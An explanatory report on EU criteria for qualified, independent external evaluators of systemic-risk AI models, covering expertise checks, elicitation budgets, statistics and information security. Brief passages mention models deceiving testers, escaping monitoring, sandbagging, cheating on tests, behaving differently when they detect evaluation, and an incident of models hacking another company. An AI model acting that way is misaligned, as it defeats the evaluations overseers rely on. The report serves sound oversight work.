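# Qualification and independence criteria for external evaluators of systemic-risk AI models in the EU

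## What the Code requires, and of whom

External evaluators of AI models are people or organisations outside the company that built a model who test what it can do, what it tends to do and what others can make it do. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. Most of the leading companies have chosen to show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to bring in evaluators who are "adequately qualified" and "independent external". The company first applies those phrases to real organisations, with their funders, former employers and office networks, when it picks an evaluator. The regulator applies them again when it reads the company's explanation.

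### Systemic-risk models

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the law, shows that the Act applies to providers whether or not they are based in the EU.

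Only a small share of these models pose "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model enters the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would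 fall under it. In a statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. It does not explicitly require external testing. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions "internal or independent external testing" and leaves the choice open. The firm expectation that providers use external evaluators comes from the Code.

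The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from systemic-risk models, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. According to the explanatory page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, and Article 55 had by then applied for almost a year.

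### The Code and its Signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

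The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in the chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Signing does simplify a provider's relationship with its regulator, because the Commission concentrates on whether a Signatory (a provider that has signed) keeps to the Code. A Signatory that picks an unsuitable evaluator has therefore departed from the Code, but whether it has also broken Article 55 is a further legal question.

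A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", according to the text of the Act reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests that the provider could submit a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The criteria for evaluators therefore affect companies that never signed, at least as the standard against which they must explain their own measures. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the text at least every two years.

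In August 2026 the Commission listed 21 Signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Not all 21 Signatories need external evaluators, because some are small developers with no systemic-risk model, for whom the safety chapter is optional.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It receives the Model Report, in which a Signatory sets out a model's systemic risks and how it assessed them, and it chairs a taskforce of Signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) describes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. In July 2026 it sent experts from 19 organisations a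 proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and in October it published its replies to their comments on the European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The page describes the replies as current views that may change, so anyone who applies the criteria today is working with the Code's text and a scoring system still under development.

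### Three occasions for outsiders

Signatories turn to "independent external" parties on three occasions, and the conditions differ a good deal.

| | Evaluation before market placement (Appendix 3.5) | Testing after market placement (Measure 3.5) | Security review (Appendix 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | The same, with the model already on sale | Protection of the model against theft and intrusion |
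| Independence | Required | Required | Required |
| Qualifications | Three conditions in the Code | Criteria that the provider writes and publishes | None listed |
| Who pays for access | Not settled in the Code | Access is free for the evaluator | Not settled in the Code |
| When the provider may do without | Similarly safe or safer model; failed search | Similarly safe or safer model | Adequate internal expertise |

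Appendix 3.5 is the most demanding provision. A Signatory carries out a full risk assessment before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, and external evaluators conduct model evaluations as part of it, in addition to the Signatory's own. The Signatory repeats the full assessment when it has to update its Model Report, for instance because the model's capabilities have changed materially, but it need not redo work that is still valid.

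The duty also applies to each risk separately, so "adequately qualified" always means qualified for a particular risk. Every Signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. An evaluator who knows virology is of little use for the cyberattack tests, so a provider will often need more than one evaluator.

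Under Measure 3.5, the provider gives an "adequate number" of evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may set different entry criteria for each. It promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The three conditions of Appendix 3.5 do not apply to this access, so a doctoral student with no ties to the provider might well get access under Measure 3.5 but have no chance of qualifying under Appendix 3.5.

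The security reviews in Appendix 4.5 are the least demanding of the three for the provider. It needs outside reviewers only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which it initially judges for itself, and it may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. These reviews matter here mainly because the Code uses the word "independent" for all three, although a consultancy qualified to check a provider's servers is not necessarily qualified to test its model for biological risk.

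The Code's requirements do not apply to experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, or to the scientific panel that advises it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop expressly left both groups out of its scope.

### Where each criterion comes from

For an evaluation under Appendix 3.5, adequate qualification has three conditions:

1. The evaluator has significant domain expertise for the systemic risk, and is technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations.
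2. It has appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place.
3. It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The Code requires independence separately from qualification, by calling for "independent external" evaluators and defining the term in the chapter's glossary. An independent external party can be a natural or legal person, so an individual researcher can qualify as well as an institution. The party must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also be otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions, partly through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies.

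Because the Code defines independence in the glossary, a company could meet all three conditions listed in Appendix 3.5 and still choose an evaluator that depends on the company's fees. That evaluator would not fit the glossary definition of an independent external evaluator, so the company would not have complied with Appendix 3.5. The reporting rules might not catch the mistake, since the Model Report must explain the choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria", which read literally means only the three conditions. That reading seems too narrow to rely on, given the glossary definition and the AI Office's plan to score independence as well as qualification.

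A provider may go without an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must show this by comparing risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences between the two. A provider may also go without one if it searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

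### From "expert" to "assessor" to "evaluator"

The drafters of the Code changed the role of external assessors between drafts. The first draft, of November 2024, covered independent *expert* assessment of a model's risks and the provider's mitigations. The third draft, of March 2025, included a separate commitment headed "Independent external assessors". Signatories would obtain external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before placing a model on the market, and would facilitate more exploratory assessments afterwards.

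The final text has no such commitment. The drafters moved the first half of that commitment into an appendix on model evaluations and the second half into a measure on post-market monitoring. They also renamed the assessors "evaluators" and narrowed their role. A model evaluation is one input to a risk assessment. Under the final text, other inputs, such as threat modelling and estimates of probable harm, remain the provider's work, as does deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This makes qualifications easier to check, because an evaluator must understand the risk and know how to test for it, but need not be competent to judge whether the model should be released.

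### Who does this work

Four kinds of organisation were evaluating AI models externally in 2026. Some are non-profits, such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. Others are firms that sell testing and security services, such as Gray Swan and Irregular. Governments also have their own institutes. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also writes guidance for third-party evaluators. Universities more often devise tests than run them on unreleased models. Researchers at Stanford, for example, built Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that AI companies have used on their own models.

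None of the four types of evaluator is automatically a safe choice. Firms are the most likely to depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. A government institute doesn't depend on those fees, but the chairs of the safety chapter praised the British one for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an independence check has to consider ties through former employees. A university group may have excellent specialists but only ordinary campus network security.

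Membership of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators is also little evidence of competence. The Network brings together research institutions, industry and government bodies, and the European Commission reports that it grew out of a workshop in December 2024 attended by more than 70 organisations. An organisation belongs to the Network if it took part in one of two workshops and agreed to join, so membership mainly shows interest in the subject.

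The AI Office has planned a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that workshop points to proposals from Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations. It treats the criteria from the July workshop as a baseline; embedded evaluators might need further qualifications and safeguards, such as cooling-off periods.

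### A hypothetical evaluator

One invented organisation will serve as the example for every check. It has 25 staff and wants to test whether a new systemic-risk model poses a biological risk by helping someone produce or spread a dangerous pathogen. The provider intends to put the model on the EU market, so Appendix 3.5 applies.

The evaluator's income is EUR 6 million a year. Of this, EUR 1.2 million (20%) is fees from the provider of the model it wants to test, EUR 0.6 million (10%) comes from other providers, and EUR 4.2 million (70%) comes from grants. Two of the evaluator's 25 staff used to work for the provider of the model, and one of them still holds shares in that provider.

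The money, the former employees and the shares are relevant to the glossary definition, under which the question is whether they amount to "dependence". The Code sets no percentage at which a fee does so. None of the three bears directly on the three qualification conditions.

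## Checking an evaluator's expertise

The first condition in Appendix 3.5 requires expertise in the risk as well as skill and experience in testing models. A provider that checks only one of these two requirements may get a badly wrong measurement and not notice.

Suppose two virologists with no experience of testing models enter forty questions about a pathogen into a model's chat window. The model refuses to answer half of them, and the virologists report that it would be little help to an attacker. They have measured only how often it refuses. An experienced tester would have asked for a version of the model with fewer safeguards, or at least tried other wordings, and might have got thirty good answers.

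Engineers working without a virologist make a different mistake. They build a large, well-run test from textbook microbiology, the model scores 95%, and they report a serious danger. But a lack of textbook knowledge seldom stops people from making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wants reviewers to catch this flaw in a test's design. The same engineers could also miss a real danger by leaving out the laboratory step at which most novices fail.

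The Forum adds that experts who combine both skills "remain scarce". The European Commission buys the two skills partly separately. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, for outside help with the Commission's own assessments of models, has five lots for particular risks and a sixth for the software, cloud support and methods needed to test AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at EUR 9.08 million.

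### The indicative qualifications

In Appendix 3.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues list three "indicative qualifications" for evaluation teams:

1. a doctorate, a record of recognised, peer-reviewed papers, or comparable experience as a researcher or engineer, in each case bearing on the risk in question;
2. a role in creating a method of model evaluation for that risk, which must be published and either peer-reviewed or in wide use;
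3. three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or from work with directly transferable knowledge.

The list joins its three items with "or" and covers technical expertise "and/or" domain knowledge, so satisfying one item is not enough to meet both halves of the condition in Appendix 3.5. For example, a doctorate in virology satisfies the first item but does not show that its holder has ever tested a model.

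It is unclear whether the list of qualifications in Appendix 3.4 applies to external evaluators. Appendix 3.5 has them conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes 3.4, and 3.4 refers to the teams responsible for evaluations without limiting itself to the provider's own staff. But Appendix 3.5 has its own definition of adequate qualification and refers back to 3.4 only for access, information, time and other resources. The reporting rules also link Appendix 3.4 with "internal model evaluation teams" and Appendix 3.5 with external evaluators. It seems slightly more likely that the list does not apply, but this makes little practical difference because the qualifications are only indicative. A PhD, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient. A provider can sensibly use the list as a first filter and record why it accepted someone who meets none of the items.

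The team must "combine" the two kinds of knowledge, so no single member needs both, though a researcher working alone does. If the evaluator is an organisation, the provider should assess the people who will do the evaluation, and ask for their names and the number of days each will spend on it, because a famous institute's only leading virologist may be on another project at the time. The Code lets a provider rely on an external evaluator's assurances that its staffing is adequate, but does not extend this permission to assurances about expertise.

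Publications are weaker evidence of expertise than they look. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points on a capability index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Part of that lag depends on estimated test dates, and in the 746 papers that gave a date, the median was only 3.52 points. Only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, which can change a result greatly. The sample covers applied fields such as medicine and law, and specialist safety evaluators may well do better, but a provider still has to read a candidate's papers to see which models were tested, and how.

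When an evaluator is credited on a joint project, a provider should ask who chose the tasks, who ran the model and who found the errors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in three joint testing exercises by government AI institutes. In one of them, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data and contributed to the analysis, and its staff are co-authors of the report. There is no record that it ran the models, so the credit does not show whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone. The paper's opposite example is the EU AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed.

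### What a team must know for each risk

The Code does not list the knowledge that each of its four mandatory risks calls for. The table infers it from the Code's definitions.

| Risk | What the team must know | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The steps from an idea to a working weapon of the relevant kind, and where people usually fail | Laboratory or arms-control work on that kind of weapon; sample test questions, with reasons why each step is hard |
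| Loss of control | How developers train models and run them as agents; how a model might deceive testers, escape monitoring or copy itself | Tests that other organisations have adopted; records of agent runs and the team's reading of them |
| Cyber offence | How attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities and move through a defended network | Vulnerabilities credited to staff; penetration tests; a working, isolated test environment |
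| Harmful manipulation | Research on persuasion, influence campaigns and experiments with human participants | Experiments with a published advance plan and ethical approval; tests that use long conversations |

The first row covers four sciences, which the Code treats as one systemic risk. Few small teams know all four, and an expert on nerve agents may know little about viruses. The practical approach is to match evaluators to the provider's risk scenarios and make sure that the evaluators together cover every scenario. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the check on information security should also consider security clearance.

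Experience in cyber offence is the easiest to verify, since a discovered vulnerability usually has a public record with the finder's name. But that experience can be narrow. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that models perform very differently across areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how a model would do in others. A team of web-security specialists could miss what a model can do with industrial control systems.

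Loss of control is the clearest candidate for the Code's relaxed rule on nascent fields, because few people have worked on it for long. Research experience in machine learning or software security transfers well, but a career in AI policy probably doesn't prepare someone to run tests. Interviewers can usefully ask how the team would distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming, since the Code expects evaluators to use techniques that minimise such "sandbagging".

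The Code's definition of harmful manipulation stresses long exchanges and people who do not realise that someone is influencing them. A team that has only asked volunteers to rate single persuasive paragraphs has tested little of this.

Providers are most likely to choose an evaluator with expertise in the wrong risk when they already have a supplier they like. For example, a security firm that has tested a provider's last three models for hacking, and done it well, might offer to test for biological risks too. The contract is already in place, but nothing in the firm's record shows that it can write a good biology question or judge the answer.

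### Filling gaps with subcontractors

Appendix 3.5 does not mention subcontractors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend using subcontractors wherever one organisation lacks the breadth or depth for an audit, and expect this to be common for some years. They propose that a lead auditor coordinate the work and take responsibility for all of it, including the scope, the conclusions and the report. The proposal is for audits of whole companies, but the arrangement also suits model evaluations.

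The AI Office has hired a team of this kind. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the group that won the tender's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group and does the red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). SecureBio assesses biological threats and SaferAI does the risk modelling. Three subcontractors add threat modelling (GovAI), wider knowledge of these weapons (Nemesys Insights) and the engineering of evaluations (Equistamp). SecureBio (2026) describes its work as supplying existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, writing new ones, and measuring how human experts do on them for comparison. The group shows how such a team can divide its work, but because it works for the regulator, its selection doesn't prove that its members would qualify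 under Appendix 3.5 for a given provider.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that the lead in such an arrangement might be a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A provider can also ask the lead to explain, without the subcontractor in the room, why the biology questions are hard and what a middling score would mean. If the lead can't, the provider should treat the subcontractor as the real evaluator and apply every check to it, including those for independence.

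If the plan has a subcontracted expert only write the questions, that expert will not see the model's answers, which may contain a dangerous shortcut that the scoring rules do not cover. At least one domain expert should read a sample of the answers.

### Testing competence directly

AI evaluators do not yet have formal competence standards like those for accredited laboratories in other fields, but a provider can still ask candidates to demonstrate their skills. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, is a good source of questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, wrote it. The guide covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and mainly how to run existing ones. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, measures of a model's tendencies, and uplift studies,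 which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Mastery of the guide is therefore a minimum, because the Code includes red-teaming and uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods.

Elicitation, or bringing out a model's full capability, is the skill with the largest measured effect. The UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which researchers varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each model could use. They estimated the longest task, measured in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model would complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Around 8% of the exercises were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator that stopped at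 2.5 million would have reported about a seventh of the task length reached at 50 million, even if its code and arithmetic were correct.

Some tests don't need such large budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. Scores on written biology questions may therefore level off too, but perhaps not on tasks in which the model runs biological software. A competent team checks by running the test at several budgets and seeing whether the score is still rising. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, and adds that a flat curve may only reflect restrictions in the test. Under the Code, elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, so the team should also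 be able to say which attacker it has in mind and what resources that attacker would have.

Statistical practice is easier to examine because a candidate can explain it in writing. The International Network's guide recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% kept unseen for the final score. Teams that tune on the questions they later score may overstate what the model can do, and the guide ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

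A good candidate will point out that the split makes the held-back score less precise. Holding back 25% of a 200-question test sets aside only 50 questions. If the model answers 60% of those correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 14 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 74%. If the provider treats 70% as the level of concern, this result can't establish whether the model has reached it. A weak team would report the 60% without mentioning this uncertainty. The guide's percentages are only a starting point, and it advises evaluators to work out beforehand how many questions they need.

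To judge how well a team debugs its evaluations, a provider can ask for the records of an earlier evaluation and a list of the faults the team found in it. A team that found none probably did not look for any. Models misread instructions, refuse in subtle ways or cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online, and an average score may show none of this. The guide tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and to compare any automatic grader with human graders on a sample. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and that it may have detected them even if it does not say so.

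The most demanding trial is to have the candidate replicate a known result. The provider picks a model already on the market with a published score, supplies the documentation, and asks for a score, the full records and an explanation of any difference. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replications often reveal errors in the original testing, so a mismatch is not a reason to reject a candidate. Rejecting everyone whose score differs would select for agreement with the provider. Instead, the provider judges the team on whether it notices the difference and finds the cause.

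Such trials take time on both sides, and very strict ones could shrink an already small pool of evaluators. For an organisation with a long public record, closely reviewing two recent evaluations may be enough. Small and medium-sized providers that lack the staff to run these checks may ask the AI Office for support.

### Skills that have gone out of date

An evaluator that was excellent in 2024 may no longer be competent. Models can outgrow the tests of even the best-resourced evaluators. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's suite of narrow hacking exercises, within the 2.5-million-token limit. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure how far beyond that the models' abilities went.

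The Code sets no limit on how old an evaluator's experience can be, but it does require "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. A provider can ask for the newest model the team has tested and how the team changed its methods as a result. Evidence more than a year old should carry little weight on the testing half of the condition. Domain knowledge lasts longer. A virologist's understanding of how cultures fail stays valid when a new model is released, although their sense of which questions are still hard for a model becomes outdated.

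### The hypothetical evaluator's team

The hypothetical evaluator assigns six of its 25 staff to the biological test: three engineers, a statistician and two virologists with PhDs, one of whom spent five years in a high-containment laboratory. In 2024 the organisation published a test of laboratory troubleshooting that several other groups now use. On paper, the team meets all three indicative qualifications and satisfies both parts of the condition.

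The provider's risk scenarios include airborne spread of a pathogen, and nobody on the team knows about aerosols. The evaluator proposes subcontracting an aerosol scientist to write that part of the test and read the model's answers. The published test is a second weakness. The best current models get 97% of it right, so the provider would learn almost nothing new from a high score, and the virologists have to write harder questions before the evaluation starts. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The provider therefore also asks the team to give the new questions to human experts and report their scores beside the model's.

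In the replication trial, the team tests an older model on 50 questions and gets 52%, compared with a published score of 71%. The gap is larger than the margin of error. The team's engineers read the transcripts, see that a length limit was cutting off the model's longer answers, remove the limit and get 69%. The team passes, and finding and fixing the fault is better evidence of skill than matching the published score at the first attempt would have been.

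The two employees who used to work for the provider are both engineers on this team and have most of its experience in elicitation. If they have to stand aside after the independence check, the only engineer left has never led an evaluation. The provider should therefore judge the team's expertise both with and without them. The evaluator meets the first condition for biological risk once the aerosol scientist is under contract and the harder questions are written, but if the two engineers stand aside, it also needs to find another experienced tester.

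## Checking an evaluator's information security

The other two conditions in Appendix 3.5, "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" and an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, concern the information an evaluator handles during a test. The Code names no standard or certificate for either. A provider could cite the same wording to justify accepting a page of assurances from one evaluator and requiring another to have the kind of security department a bank has.

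### What "appropriate" can mean

The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Weak protocols are therefore not appropriate because they are unsuitable, and a provider cannot demand controls that protect nothing the evaluator will hold, because those controls are unnecessary.

The Code does not define "internal" and "external" protocols. A workable reading is that internal protocols cover the evaluator's own staff, devices and storage, while external ones cover its exchanges with the provider, subcontractors and cloud companies.

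The provider's Security Goal is a standard for judging an evaluator's security. In it, a Signatory names the attackers that its security measures should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. An evaluator that stores a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should meet the provider's own Security Goal, because such a group will attack whichever of the two organisations is easier to break into. The Code supports this by requiring the provider to keep a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored. The same goal would be excessive for an evaluator that only sends questions over the internet, because it holds no weights.

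The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so an exempt model may have no Security Goal. The condition on evaluators still applies, although there is less to protect.

### What the evaluator will hold

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. Their project drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. The categories focus on the provider's model, but the evaluator also needs to keep its private test questions from the provider. A provider that sees them could train its next model on them, even by accident, which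 would make later scores much less informative. The Code therefore forbids providers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluator's express permission.

The protocols below are one way to match security to what the evaluator holds.

| What the evaluator holds | Main danger | Protocols that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Login to an unreleased model with its usual safeguards | A thief gets early access | Named accounts, two-factor login, an expiry date |
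| Login to a version with few safeguards | A thief gets a willing assistant for an attack | The same, plus few users, managed laptops and logs that someone reads |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Attackers get usable instructions | Encrypted storage, a deletion date, rules on what the report may contain |
| The provider's technical documents | Competitors learn how the model works | Named readers, viewing on the provider's system, no copies |
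| Weights | Nobody can recall a stolen copy | The provider's Security Goal, background checks |
| Private test questions | The provider trains on them | A ban on logging, questions held in reserve, or a secure enclave |

Some of the most likely leaks are ordinary mistakes. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank threats by the attacker's resources and by how much deliberate intent each requires. State espionage ranks highest on both, and an access key posted publicly by mistake is at the bottom. A checker should therefore ask early where the evaluator keeps its keys and how quickly it can cancel them.

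### What the evidence proves

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. It does not show that the controls are strong. It also covers only a stated scope, which might include the head office but leave out the cloud account where the tests run. The checker should ask for the scope and for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the organisation has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits.

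A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of an organisation's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the failures the accountant found. Type 2 is more useful, and the list of failures is the part to read. A new evaluator cannot produce a Type 2 report on demand, because even three months is much longer than the 20 business days the Code suggests for a public call for evaluators.

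In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into the evaluator's systems, and the result depends on how much effort they put in. Two testers working for a week put in two person-weeks, while the ten attackers in the Code's definition would put in about 130 over three months. A clean report from the smaller test rules out little beyond the easy ways in. The checker should also ask which systems the testers attacked and whether they came back to confirm the repairs.

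Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Appendix 3.5 applies this rule to external evaluators' access, so the rule covers an evaluator's engineers if they work with the weights, but probably not colleagues who only use an ordinary interface. A background check can confirm someone's identity and past jobs, and may reveal a criminal record where national law allows asking about one, but it can't predict whether that person will be careless.

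Security clearances matter only when a test uses classified material, such as some details of weapons design. Governments grant them to individuals after vetting that can take months, and other countries may not accept them. A clearance is not evidence that the evaluator's network is secure. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of evaluation methods, so a team without clearances can still test a model on an unclassified stand-in, though the test will be somewhat less realistic. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information.

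An evaluator with none of these documents can still show how it protects information. The checker can ask it to list everyone who can use the test account, to cancel one person's access immediately, and to explain what would happen if a laptop went missing that night. This takes about an hour and may reveal more about daily habits than a certificate does.

### Where the test runs

Usually, the model stays on the provider's servers and the evaluator queries it through an interface, so the evaluator never holds the weights and mainly has to protect its access keys and the model's answers. Interfaces that expose more of the model's workings carry more risk. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators could work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible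 next words. It also describes interfaces that allow some inspection of a model's internals without direct access to its weights. In all these cases the provider's servers receive the test questions, so the evaluator depends on the provider's promise not to keep them.

Testing on the provider's premises, or on its devices, moves much of the security burden to the provider. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists company-managed devices, escorts and secure review rooms among the safeguards. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site testing but thought it would be hard to arrange across borders because states might fear espionage. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime, and some have since taken place. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood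 Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had hacked another company. These visits examined internal practices and incidents, but the same security arrangements could be used for an evaluation under Appendix 3.5.

On-site work gives the provider more control over the evaluator, because the provider owns the machine that runs the test and may inspect the evaluator's notes before they leave the building. At OpenAI, the visiting evaluators could not query the model involved in the incident.

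A secure enclave could protect both the evaluator and the provider. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and it produces cryptographic proof of which program ran. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor, describes a "verifiable clean room" in which the evaluator supplies the questions and code, the provider supplies the weights, and only the results of the agreed computation leave.

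Enclave trials began with public material and have since moved to confidential models and prompts. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test that the non-profit ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They used NVIDIA H100 enclaves and an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial on one of Google's proprietary models, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts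 or responses.

The trial ran sets of prompts on Flash-Lite, a small model, so it leaves open whether enclaves can handle the largest models or agents that work for hours with many tools. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reported that enclaves could not yet spread a model across several graphics processors, though newer hardware may have eased this limit. It also listed known attacks on enclaves. Enclaves can also make debugging harder. If only scores leave the enclave, the evaluator cannot see whether the model refused or ran out of space, so the two sides should agree beforehand that the evaluator gets full transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

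A locked room or an enclave can make up for an evaluator's weak servers, but not for every weakness in its security. The evaluator's staff still leave with knowledge of the model, and they probably write the report on their own computers. The second condition therefore still applies, though the evaluator's own protocols have less to cover.

### Security demands that only large firms can meet

Providers have good reason to be strict, because a careless evaluator could undo years of their own security work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) asks assessors to show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it, and stresses security guarantees for models with fewer safeguards.

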